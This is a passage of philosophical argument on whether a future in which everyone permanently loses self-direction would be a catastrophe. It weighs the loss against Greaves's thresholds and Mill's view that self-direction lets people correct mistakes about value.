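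The case for catastrophe is stronger if self-direction is a large part of what makes a life good. If it accounts for a share s of a life's value, and everyone permanently loses it but keeps everything else, the future loses a share s of its value. This is a catastrophe by Greaves's lower threshold if s is more than half, and by the stricter one if s is more than nine-tenths. Many people would accept that self-direction matters a great deal, but few would say it matters more than love, knowledge, health and pleasure put together. One could instead say that those other goods count only in a self-directed life. The loss would then be total, but this view also implies that kindness and music do no good to someone with severe dementia, which is hard to believe.

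The size of the loss also depends on whether the wrong happens once or continues. If the wrong is changing people against their will, it happens only to the generation that was changed. If 10 billion people lived through the change and a trillion were born after it, that generation would be about 1 per cent of everyone concerned. If the wrong is living without the power to direct one's own values, it could recur in every generation. The contented population's children never had other preferences to lose, so only this second wrong could apply to them. Whether it does depends on whether they could seriously consider another way of life or only hear about one.

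Mill's argument makes self-direction important as a means of discovering mistakes about value. If people need it for that, losing it could be as bad as the mistakes they would then fail to correct, even if self-direction is worth little in itself. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a society's values are so wrong that a future built on them would be almost worthless, and that people would have corrected them if they had kept the power to do so. Losing that power then reduces the future's expected value by about a fifth. To reach Greaves's lower threshold, the chance of such a mistake would have to be more than one in two.
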